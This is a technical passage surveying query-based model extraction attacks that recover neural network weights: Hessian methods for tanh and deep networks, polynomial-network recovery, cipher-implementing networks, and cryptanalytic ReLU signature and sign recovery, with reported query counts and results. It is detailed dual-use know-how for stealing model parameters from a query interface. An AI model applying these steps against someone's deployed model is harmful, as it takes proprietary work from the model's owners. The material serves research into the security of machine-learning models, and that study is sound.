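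Nearly parallel neurons are one likely cause of failure. In the earlier example, the weight vectors were 53 degrees apart, and the direction halfway between them scored 0.94. When two vectors are 5 degrees apart, the halfway direction scores 0.999996, almost the same as the true directions. An error of 10⁻⁵ in the space can then merge the two maxima, so that the search returns a single direction between the two vectors.

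A neuron with a tiny output weight is hard to find because that weight multiplies its contribution to every Hessian. If the output weight is 0.001, the contribution is 1,000 times smaller than with a weight of 1, and α, which depends on squared contributions, can fall by a factor of a million. If the error bound for all directions carries over to this case, it would rise about 32-fold. The attacker can avoid this by leaving the neuron out and treating its contribution as noise. This leaves parameter recovery incomplete, but a functional copy loses little accuracy because a tanh neuron with this output weight never contributes more than 0.001 to the output.

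Some neurons rarely reach the curved part of their activation function. For example, if w has length one and the inputs are standard normal, the number inside tanh(w·x + 5) lies between −2 and 2 for only about one input in 740. Making the inputs five times larger raises this share to about 19%, but an interface may not accept such inputs. If no permitted input reaches the curved part, a tanh neuron is nearly constant, and queries provide almost no information about its weights. A very long weight vector causes a different problem. The neuron tanh(100 w·x) curves strongly only within about 0.02 of the boundary w·x = 0, so random inputs mostly miss this region, and a finite-difference step of 0.01 is too coarse to measure the curvature there.

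Redundant neurons make the true weights impossible to determine, and they can also mislead an attacker who relies on knowing m. If two of 100 neurons are exact duplicates, the Hessians span at most 99 dimensions. Assuming 100 adds a direction that contains only noise, so it is safer to count the singular values that stand out from the noise. The search can then recover a 99-neuron network that computes the same function. Fiedler and colleagues consider this useful because it would compress an oversized network to its smallest equivalent.

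## What changes when the network has several hidden layers?

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first layer instead of the input. The input direction that affects it most depends on how steeply each first-layer neuron responds, which varies between inputs. The Hessian of a deeper network is still a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each neuron, but only the first layer's matrices stay the same at every input.

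### The Hessian for two hidden layers

Take a network in which two first-layer neurons feed one second-layer neuron:

u(x) = β_1 φ(w_1·x + b_1) + β_2 φ(w_2·x + b_2) + c, and f(x) = φ(u(x)).

By the chain rule, the gradient of f is φ'(u)∇u. Differentiating this product gives

∇²f = φ'(u) ∇²u + φ''(u) ∇u ∇uᵀ.

The function u is a network with one hidden layer, so ∇²u is a mixture of w_1w_1ᵀ and w_2w_2ᵀ, as before. Its gradient is the single vector

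∇u = β_1 φ'(w_1·x + b_1) w_1 + β_2 φ'(w_2·x + b_2) w_2,

so the second term adds one more rank-one matrix.

For full layers, let the columns of W_1 and W_2 hold the weight vectors of the two layers, and let G_1(x) be the diagonal matrix of the first-layer slopes φ'(w_i·x + b_i). Adding up the terms of all second-layer neurons gives

∇²f(x) = W_1 S_1(x) W_1ᵀ + V_2(x) S_2(x) V_2(x)ᵀ, with V_2(x) = W_1 G_1(x) W_2.

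The diagonal matrices S_1 and S_2 hold the coefficients. In 2019, Fornasier and colleagues introduced this form and called the columns of V_2 entangled weights, because each combines a second-layer weight vector with the weights of the first layer. For a third layer, V_3 = W_1G_1W_2G_2W_3, and the pattern continues for further layers.

Multiplying out ∇u ∇uᵀ hides this structure because it produces mixed terms like w_1w_2ᵀ + w_2w_1ᵀ, which have rank two. With 100 first-layer neurons, these terms and the matrices w_iw_iᵀ can span 5,050 dimensions. If the second layer has ten neurons, grouping the terms by second-layer neuron expresses the Hessian at any one input as a mixture of only 110 rank-one matrices.

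### Keeping the entangled weights still

Suppose that φ is tanh, β_1 and β_2 are both 1, the first-layer weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their biases are 0.2 and −0.3. At the input (0, 0), the slopes are 0.961 and 0.915, so the entangled vector is

0.961·(1, 0) + 0.915·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.510, 0.732),

which points 26 degrees away from the first axis. At (1, 0), the first neuron's slope falls to 0.305 and the angle grows to 41 degrees. The Hessians at these two inputs therefore contain different rank-one matrices, and Hessians from many scattered inputs don't share a small space that an attacker could search. At (0.01, 0), however, the vector has turned by only 0.1 degrees.

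Fiedler and colleagues therefore measure all the Hessians on a small sphere around one input x*. These Hessians lie close to the space spanned by the first layer's matrices and the entangled ones at x*. The error in the estimated space is at most roughly proportional to

(ε + CR)/√α,

where ε is the error in the measured Hessians, R is the radius of the sphere, C grows with the size of the weights, and α measures the weakest of the independent ways in which the Hessians vary, as in the previous section.

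A smaller radius reduces the drift of the entangled vectors, but it also makes the Hessians more alike, which lowers α. At x* itself, a network with ten outputs has only ten Hessians, so the attacker can separate 200 neurons only by using the small differences between nearby inputs. In tests with 100 inputs, radii between 0.01 and 1 worked well, and a radius of 10 still recovered many of the vectors.

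### From entangled vectors to a network

The method of Fiedler and colleagues has four steps, with different levels of support.

| Step | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the space from Hessians near x* | Span of all the rank-one matrices | Proved if α is large enough |
| Search the space for rank-one matrices | First-layer and entangled vectors, without lengths or signs | Proved under a strict condition on the vectors |
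| Assign each vector to a layer | First, inner and last layers | Heuristic |
| Fit the remaining scales and biases | The complete network | Heuristic |

The first two steps need on the order of d²m queries, where m now counts the neurons in all layers. Measuring each Hessian takes on the order of d² queries, and it takes on the order of m Hessians to span the space. If the network has k outputs, each query returns all k, so measuring Hessians at about m/k inputs can be enough.

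The second step, the vector search described earlier, is guaranteed to work only if the vectors from all layers, rescaled to length one, satisfy Σ (w·x)² ≤ 1 + ν for every unit vector x, with ν below about 0.24. Many deep networks violate this condition. Suppose the first-layer weight vectors are perpendicular. Every entangled vector lies in their span, so if x is a unit entangled vector, the first-layer terms add up to 1 and the vector's own term adds another 1. The sum is then at least 2, but the condition allows at most about 1.24. Yet Fiedler and colleagues report that perpendicular weights gave better results than random ones, so the search works well even in cases its proof doesn't cover. For deep networks, the evidence for this step is therefore mainly experimental.

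Those experiments used random tanh networks. Fiedler and colleagues also apply tanh to the outputs and count the output neurons as the last layer, so their three-layer networks have two hidden layers in the usual sense. With 100 inputs, ten outputs and two to four layers, the search usually found every vector when the network had fewer than 1,000 neurons, and it returned no false ones. A vector counted as found if the error was at most 0.05, or about 3 degrees. Fiedler and colleagues computed the Hessians directly from the known weights in these tests, but they report that estimating the Hessians by finite differences had a negligible effect at this stage.

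The limit on the number of neurons was roughly d times the number of outputs, and the depth and shape of the network hardly mattered. Fiedler and colleagues point out that more inputs make the vectors less parallel, and that more outputs make a neuron's contribution less likely to be small everywhere. Counting dimensions also gives nearly the same limit. Close to x*, a Hessian changes almost linearly with the input, so the Hessians of one output span about d + 1 dimensions. With 10 outputs and 100 inputs, this gives 1,010 dimensions, which is close to the observed limit of 1,000 and far below the 4,950 that the counting limit for rank-one matrices would allow.

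The search returns a list of vectors without showing which layer each one belongs to. Only first-layer vectors stay the same when the input changes, so the attacker identifies them by measuring new Hessians far from x* and checking which vectors still match. To find the last layer, the attacker leaves out one output at a time and re-estimates the space. An output neuron's entangled vector appears only in that output's Hessians, so it disappears when the output is left out, while vectors from earlier layers usually remain.

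Neither test separates one inner layer from another, so the method can assign vectors to layers only in networks of at most three layers. The attacker must also know the width of each layer. Fiedler and colleagues tested the assignment on networks with 50 inputs, ten outputs and 100 to 200 neurons. Each error below is the largest among the vectors assigned to a layer, averaged over five trials. The ranges cover the different network sizes and shapes.

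| Layers | Largest error, first layer | Largest error, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01–0.07 |
| 4 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.05 |

An error of 0.07 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees. Fiedler and colleagues attribute the errors to the first two steps because the method assigned the vectors to the correct layers.

The attacker can now begin to separate out the second layer. In the example, (1.510, 0.732) equals 0.961 times (1, 0) plus 0.915 times (0.6, 0.8), and no other coefficients work. These coefficients are the second-layer weights, both 1, multiplied by the first-layer slopes. For a whole layer, multiplying V_2 by the pseudo-inverse of W_1 does the same calculation and gives G_1W_2.

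The lengths of the recovered vectors, the slopes and the biases are still unknown. In a network with 50 inputs and layers of 50, 50 and 10 neurons, these are only 280 numbers, compared with 5,610 weights and biases in total. The last step uses gradient descent to fit them to the target network's outputs on random inputs. When Fiedler and colleagues supplied the exact entangled vectors, this step recovered the remaining parameters, and 1,000 samples worked about as well as 10,000.

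Fiedler and colleagues also compared the complete method with ordinary training of a randomly initialised network of the same shape on d²m outputs from the target network. Ordinary training failed to reach a small error, either on average or at the worst test input, for any architecture tested. The complete method had much smaller errors of both kinds, although it was less accurate than fitting with the exact entangled vectors. Ordinary training also did much better when it started from the recovered vectors. The tests included networks of up to five layers, but for those with more than three, the researchers supplied the correct layer assignment.

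They describe the amount of data as comparable, but d²m leaves out constants. For the network with 5,610 parameters, d²m is 275,000. Their settings allow measurements at up to 220 inputs to find the space and 400 to find the first layer, with about 5,000 queries at each input. The complete method could therefore use about 3.1 million queries, 11 times as many as ordinary training used.

### Which deep networks this covers

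The layers must not widen, so d ≥ m_1 ≥ m_2 and so on. With three first-layer neurons and two inputs, for example, an entangled vector has infinitely many decompositions into first-layer vectors, and the step that recovers W_2 fails. The search doesn't need this restriction. In the assignment tests, the method found and assigned the vectors of some networks with 50 inputs and more than 100 first-layer neurons. A wider network can still qualify if it consists of separate subnetworks that each narrow from layer to layer.

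The activation must be smooth and the weights must be generic. The layer assignment was designed for S-shaped activations such as tanh. The tests used random weight vectors of length one and biases close to zero, which made the origin a suitable choice for x*. In a trained network, an attacker might have to try several points to find one where every neuron contributes enough curvature.

### Recovering one layer at a time

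An attacker can avoid entangled weights by recovering the entire first layer before starting on the second. Once they know the first layer, they can choose inputs that produce particular first-layer outputs, and so query the rest of the network directly. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach recovers every layer of certain polynomial networks.

In these networks, the activation is φ(z) = zᵏ, where k is even and at least 4. The neurons have no biases, the layers don't widen, and all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. These conditions make the output a convex function of the input, so the inputs with f(x) ≤ 1 form a convex region. The attacker samples points evenly from this region with a random walk called hit-and-run, which repeatedly picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point on that line within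 the region.

**The two moment matrices.** From these samples, the attacker computes Σ_x, the average of x xᵀ, and Σ_g, the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ. To see what they reveal, suppose the first layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, and let u = W_1ᵀx be the values that enter its activations. Because k is even, flipping the sign of any entry of u leaves the output unchanged, and the sampled region is symmetric under every such flip. Positive and negative values of u_iu_j therefore cancel on average whenever i and j differ, so the average of u uᵀ is a diagonal matrix Λ. The same argument shows that the average of the gradient with respect to u, multiplied by its own transpose, is a diagonal matrix D. In the original coordinates,

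Σ_x = (W_1ᵀ)⁻¹ Λ W_1⁻¹ and Σ_g = W_1 D W_1ᵀ,

and multiplying them gives

Σ_gΣ_x = W_1 (DΛ) W_1⁻¹.

This matrix has the same form as the product H_1H_2⁻¹ in the two-Hessian method, so its eigenvectors are the first-layer weight vectors, provided the eigenvalues are all different. The calculation needs only first derivatives. If the first layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs, the attacker first uses gradients to find the span of its weight vectors.

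To give the second layer a chosen vector y, the attacker takes the k-th root of each entry and solves W_1ᵀx = y^(1/k) for x. When k is even, a negative entry of y has a complex root, so the required input x is complex too. No interface accepts complex inputs, but the output of these polynomial networks is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree q (16 for two hidden layers with k = 4), and a weighted average of its values at more than 2q real inputs gives the exact value at a complex one. Derivatives are also easier to measure than for tanh. Along any line, the output is a polynomial of degree at most q, so q + 1 exact outputs determine all its derivatives without finite-difference error.

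**The last hidden layer.** The moment matrices fail here because the rest of the network is just the sum Σ v_j u_jᵏ. A larger v_j makes the sampled values of u_j smaller and the gradients larger, and these effects cancel exactly in the product. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so every vector is an eigenvector. Tang and colleagues therefore use two Hessians. If y is the vector that enters this layer, the Hessian is

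k(k − 1) Σ v_j (w_j·y)ᵏ⁻² w_jw_jᵀ.

One y has every entry equal to 1, and the other is a short random step away. The eigenvector method from the second section then recovers the weight vectors from the Hessians at these two points. The entries of each w_j sum to 1 by convention, so w_j·y = 1 at the first point and the coefficients there are k(k − 1)v_j, which gives the output weights. The method excludes k = 2, the quadratic case from the second section, because the two Hessians are then the same.

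### The cost of the polynomial method

For r first-layer neurons, L − 1 hidden layers and an allowed error δ in the weights, the number of queries is at most on the order of

dr + r^(L² + O(L)) δ^(−2e),

where e is 2.718…. This leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on how well conditioned the network is. The notation O(L) stands for a term that grows at most in proportion to L. The L² comes from errors that build up between layers. An error in the early weights distorts every simulated query to a later layer, and the distortion grows with depth, so the first layer needs an accuracy of about r^(−L²/2), apart from smaller terms in the exponent. Its query count then grows with the square of the required precision.

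A direct approach would treat the whole network as an arbitrary polynomial of degree k^(L−1) and take about d^(k^(L−1)) samples. With k = 4, the exponent is 16 for two hidden layers, 64 for three and 256 for four, while L² is 9, 16 and 25. Tang and colleagues also prove that regression with the neural tangent kernel, a standard model of training very wide networks on random data, needs nearly as many samples as the direct approach. This result covers only one passive method, so it doesn't rule out better ways of learning from random samples.

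The bound is still far too large for practical use. Recovering the first layer alone takes on the order of r¹³/δ² queries, which is 10¹⁷ for ten neurons and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants. Tang and colleagues tested a network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and recovered its 36 weights accurately for k = 4, 6 and 8. For the second hidden layer and the output weights, they used several Hessians and a least-squares fit instead of the exact procedure in the proof.

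The theorem also assumes that the weight matrices are well conditioned and that the eigenvalues of the moment matrices' product are clearly separated. Tang and colleagues construct a family of networks that meets all their conditions, but ordinary networks have biases, negative weights in later layers and activations other than even powers. The sampling argument depends on excluding these features. If later layers can have negative weights, for example, the region f(x) ≤ 1 need not be convex, and the guarantee for hit-and-run sampling no longer holds.

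### Networks that contain ciphers

No efficient method can recover every deep network if secure ciphers exist, because a deep network can compute a cipher. A cipher such as AES-128 scrambles a block of 128 bits using a secret key of 128 bits. Computers do this with simple operations on bits, and ReLU neurons can reproduce those operations exactly. For bits x and y,

x AND y = max(x + y − 1, 0), and x XOR y = x + y − 2 max(x + y − 1, 0),

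where XOR is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Replacing every operation in the cipher with neurons gives a deep ReLU network that has the key stored in its weights and biases.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could copy any deep network by querying it with chosen bit strings. If the network computed AES under a secret key, the copy would predict the encryption of blocks that had never been queried, which would break the cipher with a chosen-plaintext attack. The formal argument replaces AES with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no polynomial-time attacker can distinguish from a random one, even with chosen queries. Deep networks can compute such functions, so no efficient algorithm can learn every deep network, even if it chooses the inputs and only has to reproduce the network's outputs.

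The difficulty is computing time, not the number of queries. Two encrypted blocks contain 256 bits, which is almost always enough to identify one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but the best known methods for finding it aren't much faster than trying every key. By contrast, the networks of Jagielski and colleagues in the first section were hard to extract because an attacker needed too many queries.

This argument covers only inputs made of bits, but a network also accepts inputs such as 0.3 or −1, for which the cipher has no defined output. In *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Eurocrypt, 2026), Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues found that such inputs break the natural implementations of block ciphers as ReLU networks. Their attack takes time proportional to the problem size and succeeded every time against the full AES-128.

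The XOR formula can leak a key. Suppose y is a secret key bit and the attacker sends x = −1. If y is 1, the formula gives −1 + 1 − 0 = 0, which is an ordinary bit. If y is 0, it gives −1, which is not a bit. If this difference affects the final output in a recognisable way, the attacker learns y and can repeat the test for the other key bits. The cipher's later steps would hide the difference if the values were all bits, but they were not designed for other numbers.

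Gerault and colleagues also developed a protection that works for any cryptographic function. It adds a constant number of layers, and the number of added neurons grows only linearly. They prove that the protected network is correct and secure against real-valued inputs. Under the usual assumptions about ciphers, this means no efficient method can recover every deep ReLU network, even if the attacker can send any real number and read exact outputs. The protected networks are carefully constructed, so this result doesn't contradict the successful recovery of networks with random weights.

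The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) exploited this difference to break the protected version of AES-128. The protection is supposed to round each input to a bit, but they found an input value for which the rounding fails. With 128 chosen queries, they recovered the first round key, which in AES-128 is the entire key. The attack worked in four common number formats, from 16-bit to 64-bit, so higher precision doesn't prevent it.

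Kim and Lee also found that they could block their attack by adding a simple step before the rounding that forces every finite input into the range from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the cipher or weaken the proof for exact numbers, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure in the arithmetic that computers actually use.

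## How are weights recovered from ReLU networks, which have almost no curvature?

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero except where a neuron switches on or off, so the output consists of linear pieces that meet along creases. Random inputs almost never lie on a crease, so the Hessian methods described so far would almost always measure zero. But a crease normally comes from a single neuron, so an attacker who finds one can measure that neuron's weights without first separating them from those of other neurons.

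### The bend at a critical point

A critical point of a neuron is an input x at which w·x + b = 0, so that the neuron is exactly at the switch between off and on. Suppose the neuron has output weight v and no other neuron switches nearby. The attacker steps a small distance ε from x along a direction Δ, then the same distance the opposite way, and computes the second difference

f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x).

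The other neurons respond linearly to such small steps, so their contributions cancel. The neuron at its critical point is on after one step and off after the other, so it contributes εv|w·Δ|. Dividing by ε leaves v|w·Δ|.

Take the network

f(x) = max(3x₁ − 4x₂ − 3, 0) + max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0).

The input (1, 0) is a critical point of the first neuron, which has w = (3, −4), and the other neuron is on there. The output at (1, 0) is 2. With ε = 0.1, the measurements are:

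| Direction Δ | Output after the step forwards | Output after the step backwards | Second difference divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

Stepping along each coordinate separately gives 3 and 4, the absolute values of the weights. Stepping along both at once gives 1 rather than 3 + 4 = 7, so the weights have opposite signs and are proportional to (3, −4) or (−3, 4). Solving w·x + b = 0 then gives a bias of −3 or 3, respectively. For inputs with more coordinates, Carlini and colleagues compare each coordinate with the first in the same way.

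The result is the neuron's signature, meaning its weights up to an unknown common factor, which may be negative. The factor's size doesn't matter because a ReLU neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's function, but the factor's sign must be found in a separate step.

Once the attacker has a critical point, finding a signature takes about 4d queries, or about 3,100 for a 784-pixel image. That is about 1% of the number needed to estimate a single Hessian. The Hessian searches' limit of about d²/2 neurons doesn't apply, because the attacker measures one neuron at a time.

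The formula has no truncation error as long as the steps don't reach another crease, and it divides by ε rather than ε². But it depends on locating the critical point accurately. If w·x + b equals a small number s instead of zero, the measured value falls by v|s|/ε.

### Finding critical points

The attacker can find critical points by binary search along random lines. Milli and colleagues did this with gradients, but here the attacker uses slopes estimated from outputs. The search takes about one query per binary digit of precision.

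Carlini and colleagues use a faster method. If there is only one crease between two points, the output consists of two straight segments that meet at the crease, so the attacker can compute its position from the output and slope at each point. In the example, along the line x₂ = 0, the output is 1 and the slope is 1 at x₁ = 0, and the output is 6 and the slope is 4 at x₁ = 2. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1, at a height of 2. A query there returns 2, which confirms that the crease is there. If the attacker starts from x₁ = −2 instead, where the output and slope are both 0, the lines meet at x₁ = 0.5, at a height of 0. The true output there is 1.5, so the interval must contain more than one crease, and the attacker splits it and tries again.

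### Removing one layer at a time

In a deeper network, a line crosses creases from neurons in every layer, and the attacker doesn't know which layer each belongs to. Signatures help sort them. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary, so all its critical points give the same signature. A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier one, so its signature can differ between critical points.

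For example, suppose three first-layer neurons output max(x₁, 0), max(x₂, 0) and max(x₃, 0), and a second-layer neuron multiplies these by 1, 2 and 4, adds them up and subtracts 4. The second-layer neuron has critical points at (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 0.5). Steps along the three input coordinates give 1, 2 and 0 at the first point, and 0, 2 and 4 at the second. A first-layer neuron would give the same proportions at all of its critical points. Carlini and colleagues therefore collect many critical points and assign the signatures that recur to the first layer.

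Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat these as the inputs to the rest of the network. They can't set these outputs freely, because ReLU never outputs a negative number and changing the input usually changes several outputs at once. So at a critical point of a second-layer neuron, the attacker steps in many random directions, computes how each step changes the first-layer outputs, and solves linear equations for the neuron's weights.

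These equations don't determine the weights on inputs from first-layer neurons that are off at that point. In the example, the point (2, 1, −1) gives the weights (1, 2, ?), because the third first-layer neuron is off. On average about half of the neurons are off, so each critical point gives only a partial signature. The attacker merges partial signatures whose shared entries are in the same proportion. For instance, (1, 2, ?, 5) and (2, 4, 8, ?) combine to (1, 2, 4, 5). The signatures must share at least two entries, because rescaling could always make a single entry match. If some weights are still missing, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary across earlier creases until the relevant neurons switch on.

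After finding the signs, the attacker treats the layer as known and repeats the procedure on the next. The output layer has no ReLU, so ordinary least squares recovers it from outputs already collected.

### Finding the sign

The sign of the unknown factor determines on which side of its boundary a neuron is active. The attacker can't find this sign from second differences, because max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0) differ only by the linear function z and so bend equally at zero. But the attacker needs the sign to compute the layer's outputs, which are required to recover the next layer.

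If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually determine the sign of a neuron's weights by changing the value entering that neuron while holding the others fixed. In the two-neuron example, moving along (1, −1) leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged. The output is 2 at the critical point (1, 0). A step to (1.1, −0.1) raises the output to 2.7, while a step to (0.9, 0.1) leaves it at 2, so the neuron is off at (0.9, 0.1). Since 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 3 is negative there, (3, −4) has the correct sign.

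Such isolated changes aren't possible in a layer that is wider than its input, so Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. For each combination, they compute the layer's outputs at several critical points of one neuron in the next layer and check whether a single linear equation fits them all. This takes few extra queries, but the number of combinations doubles with every neuron, so a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

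### Why errors grow with depth

The equations for each layer use the recovered weights of all earlier layers, so errors carry forward. Carlini and colleagues report a typical error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights, which grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second. By the third layer, the computed inputs can be too far from the true ones for the attack to work.

The attacker can reduce the error in the recovered weights by locating each neuron's boundary more precisely. The attacker uses the approximate weights to compute points that should lie on the boundary, then searches along a short line through each one to find where the network actually bends. At every corrected point, the neuron's weights and bias must satisfy w·h + b = 0, where h is the vector of outputs from the previous layer. Solving these equations reduces the relative error from about 3·10⁻⁵ to 3·10⁻¹¹. This works only if the earlier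 layers are already accurate, so the attacker has to refine each layer before moving to the next.

### From one hidden layer to eight

The first practical attacks recovered shallow networks with limited precision. Jagielski and colleagues replaced the gradient queries of Milli and colleagues with finite differences and recovered networks with one hidden layer. At about the same time, Rolnick and Körding developed a method that works for deep networks in theory but recovered at most two layers in practice. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2020 attack with both. In the table below, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output. The earlier results are from Jagielski and colleagues for the two networks with 784 inputs, and from Rolnick and Körding for the two with ten.

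| Network | Parameters | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: largest weight error | 2020 attack: queries | 2020 attack: largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 300,000 | 0.31 | 600,000 | 8·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 0.29 | 3.0 million | 1·10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 4.2 million | 2·10⁻⁴ | 66,000 | 1·10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 7·10⁻¹² |
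| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | not tested | not tested | 230,000 | 7·10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | not tested | not tested | 370,000 | 1·10⁻¹² |

Recovering the largest network took less than an hour. But the networks with two or three hidden layers were tiny, partly because the search for signs is exponential.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the need for that search. Their main method, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point and nudges the input in the direction that most affects the target neuron compared with the others. The neuron passes the change along only on the side of the boundary where it is active, so the output usually changes more on that side. In a layer of 256 neurons, each of the others typically changes by about a sixteenth as much as the target, but their combined effect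 can still outweigh it, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result. Separate systems of linear equations give the signs in the earliest layers and in the last hidden layer.

In a test on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, the sign search took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test started from known signatures, so it did not recover the whole network.

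*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins et al., 2024) combined signature recovery with the sign search and found that signature recovery had become the bottleneck. For larger networks, the sign search took as little as 0.002% of the total time. The complete attack recovered an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues also found that the wiggle fails persistently on some neurons. In many networks, the success rate stopped improving after about 25 critical points, although they had expected more points to correct any wrong signs. The difficult neurons have close neighbours in the same layer, so any nudge that affects one also affects the others. Even one wrong sign in the second layer of a CIFAR-10 network lowered its test accuracy to about 95% of the original's.

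*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025; Eurocrypt 2026) explains why signature recovery had stalled near the third layer, a problem only partly due to rounding errors. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, the 2024 attack found only six of the fourth layer's 16 neurons in 36 hours, even when given the first three layers.

One cause is that the linear equations often have more than one solution. Suppose that at a critical point two first-layer neurons and three second-layer neurons are active. Every change in the input reaches the second layer through only two numbers, so no set of steps can determine the three weights that a third-layer neuron gives to the active second-layer neurons. With more layers, it is more likely that at least one has too few active neurons. If each of six earlier layers independently has an even chance of having enough,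 the chance that all six do is 1 in 64. In one of the MNIST networks, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique solution.

Liu and colleagues keep all possible solutions at each critical point, then intersect the sets from two points of the same neuron. A different combination of neurons is active at each point, so the intersection is smaller than either set and often contains only the true signature. This made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

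The other cause is interference from deeper layers. Carlini and colleagues had assumed that critical points of deeper neurons would give inconsistent signatures, which the attacker could discard. But if the same neurons in the layers between are on at two such points, those layers act as a fixed linear map, so the deeper neuron gives consistent signatures and looks like a neuron in the target layer. To detect this, Liu and colleagues extend the neuron's supposed boundary to where it would cross the boundaries of known neurons, and check whether the network bends there. If it doesn't, the boundary must have turned at a neuron the attacker hasn't recovered yet, so it belongs to a deeper layer. They also filter out groups that contain few critical points or merge with points already identified as deeper.

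They use the wiggle to find signs only for neurons where it gives a clear result, and solve linear equations for the rest. On the 1.2-million-weight network, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combined method got them all right, again with the earlier layers given.

The complete attack, with nothing given, produced these results:

| Target | Layers recovered | Relevant weights recovered | Coverage | Queries | Time |
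|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | all | 99.90% | 73% | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| MNIST, eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | all | 99.68% | 75% | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| MNIST, eight hidden layers of 16 neurons | first six, seventh incomplete | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

Relevant weights are those that can affect the output somewhere in the region searched, and coverage is the share of inputs whose outputs don't depend on any missing weight. The recovered MNIST network with layers of eight neurons is missing only about 20 relevant weights, but the outputs for a quarter of all inputs depend on at least one of them. For a share of inputs roughly equal to each network's coverage, the relative error in the output was at most 3·10⁻⁵ for this network and 4·10⁻⁴ for the CIFAR-10 network.

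The attack therefore reaches much deeper than before, but only in very narrow networks. In both completed cases, more than 90% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Width has mixed effects. In a test on the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, 186 of the 189 groups of critical points belonged to the correct layer, so deeper layers caused almost no interference. But comparing the solution sets becomes very slow at that width, and rounding errors remain the main obstacle in complete attacks.

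### A guarantee for one hidden layer

None of these attacks comes with a proof that it works for every network. A simple counterexample is the narrow tent from the first section. The function

max(x − a, 0) + max(x − a − δ, 0) − max(2x − 2a − δ, 0)

is zero except between a and a + δ, where it rises to a height of δ/2 and falls again. An attacker who compares slopes at distant points finds zero everywhere and concludes that there are no creases. Finding the tent takes on the order of 1/δ queries.

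*Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that provably works for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. It makes no assumptions about how far apart the weight vectors are and allows more neurons than inputs. Its goal is weaker than recovering the weights, because it returns only a functional copy, a network whose mean squared error on normally distributed inputs is below a chosen level. For example, if δ = 0.001, a network that always returns zero copies the tent with a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁰.

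The algorithm cuts a random line into equal intervals and estimates the gradient at the middle of each. It then computes the difference between the gradients for every pair of intervals, and each difference gives a candidate neuron. Finally, it uses linear regression to find the combination of candidates that best matches the target's outputs.

This could go wrong if several creases fell within the same interval. The proof shows that on a random line, creases normally fall that close together only when their neurons are nearly identical up to scale and sign. One or two neurons, or a linear function, can then replace the cluster with little loss of accuracy. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the input dimension, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and the inverse of the allowed error. Earlier hardness results suggest that no algorithm this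 efficient may exist for random inputs, so being able to choose queries probably matters.

### Activations that are straight away from zero

Many smooth activations bend only in a narrow zone and are almost straight outside it. GELU, for instance, differs from ReLU by only about 10⁻⁶ when its input is 5 or −5. Its slope rises from almost exactly 0 at −5 to almost exactly 1 at 5, so the network's gradient changes by nearly v w between the two sides, as it does across a ReLU crease. GELU produces this change without the kinks that Carlini and colleagues considered essential to their attack on ReLU networks.

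*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations. It compares neighbouring zones where the network is almost linear, and uses higher derivatives to measure what happens between them. Slopes alone aren't always enough. The sigmoid, for example, is flat on both sides of its curved zone, so the gradients there are the same and the information about the weights has to come from within the curved zone. For several activations, signatures were easier to recover than for ReLU.

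An attacker who doesn't know the activation function can plausibly identify it too, because moving an input slowly through one neuron's curved zone traces the function's shape. Keeping the activation function secret therefore gives little protection.

Isolating a neuron in this way requires the other neurons to be in their straight zones. Suppose a layer has 1,000 GELU neurons with weight vectors of length one and no biases. For standard normal inputs, nearly all the neurons receive values between −5 and 5, so their curved zones overlap. If the inputs are 10,000 times larger, fewer than one neuron on average receives a value in that range. An attacker who can't send such large inputs would have to separate the neurons' contributions, as the Hessian methods in the next section do for GELU layers.

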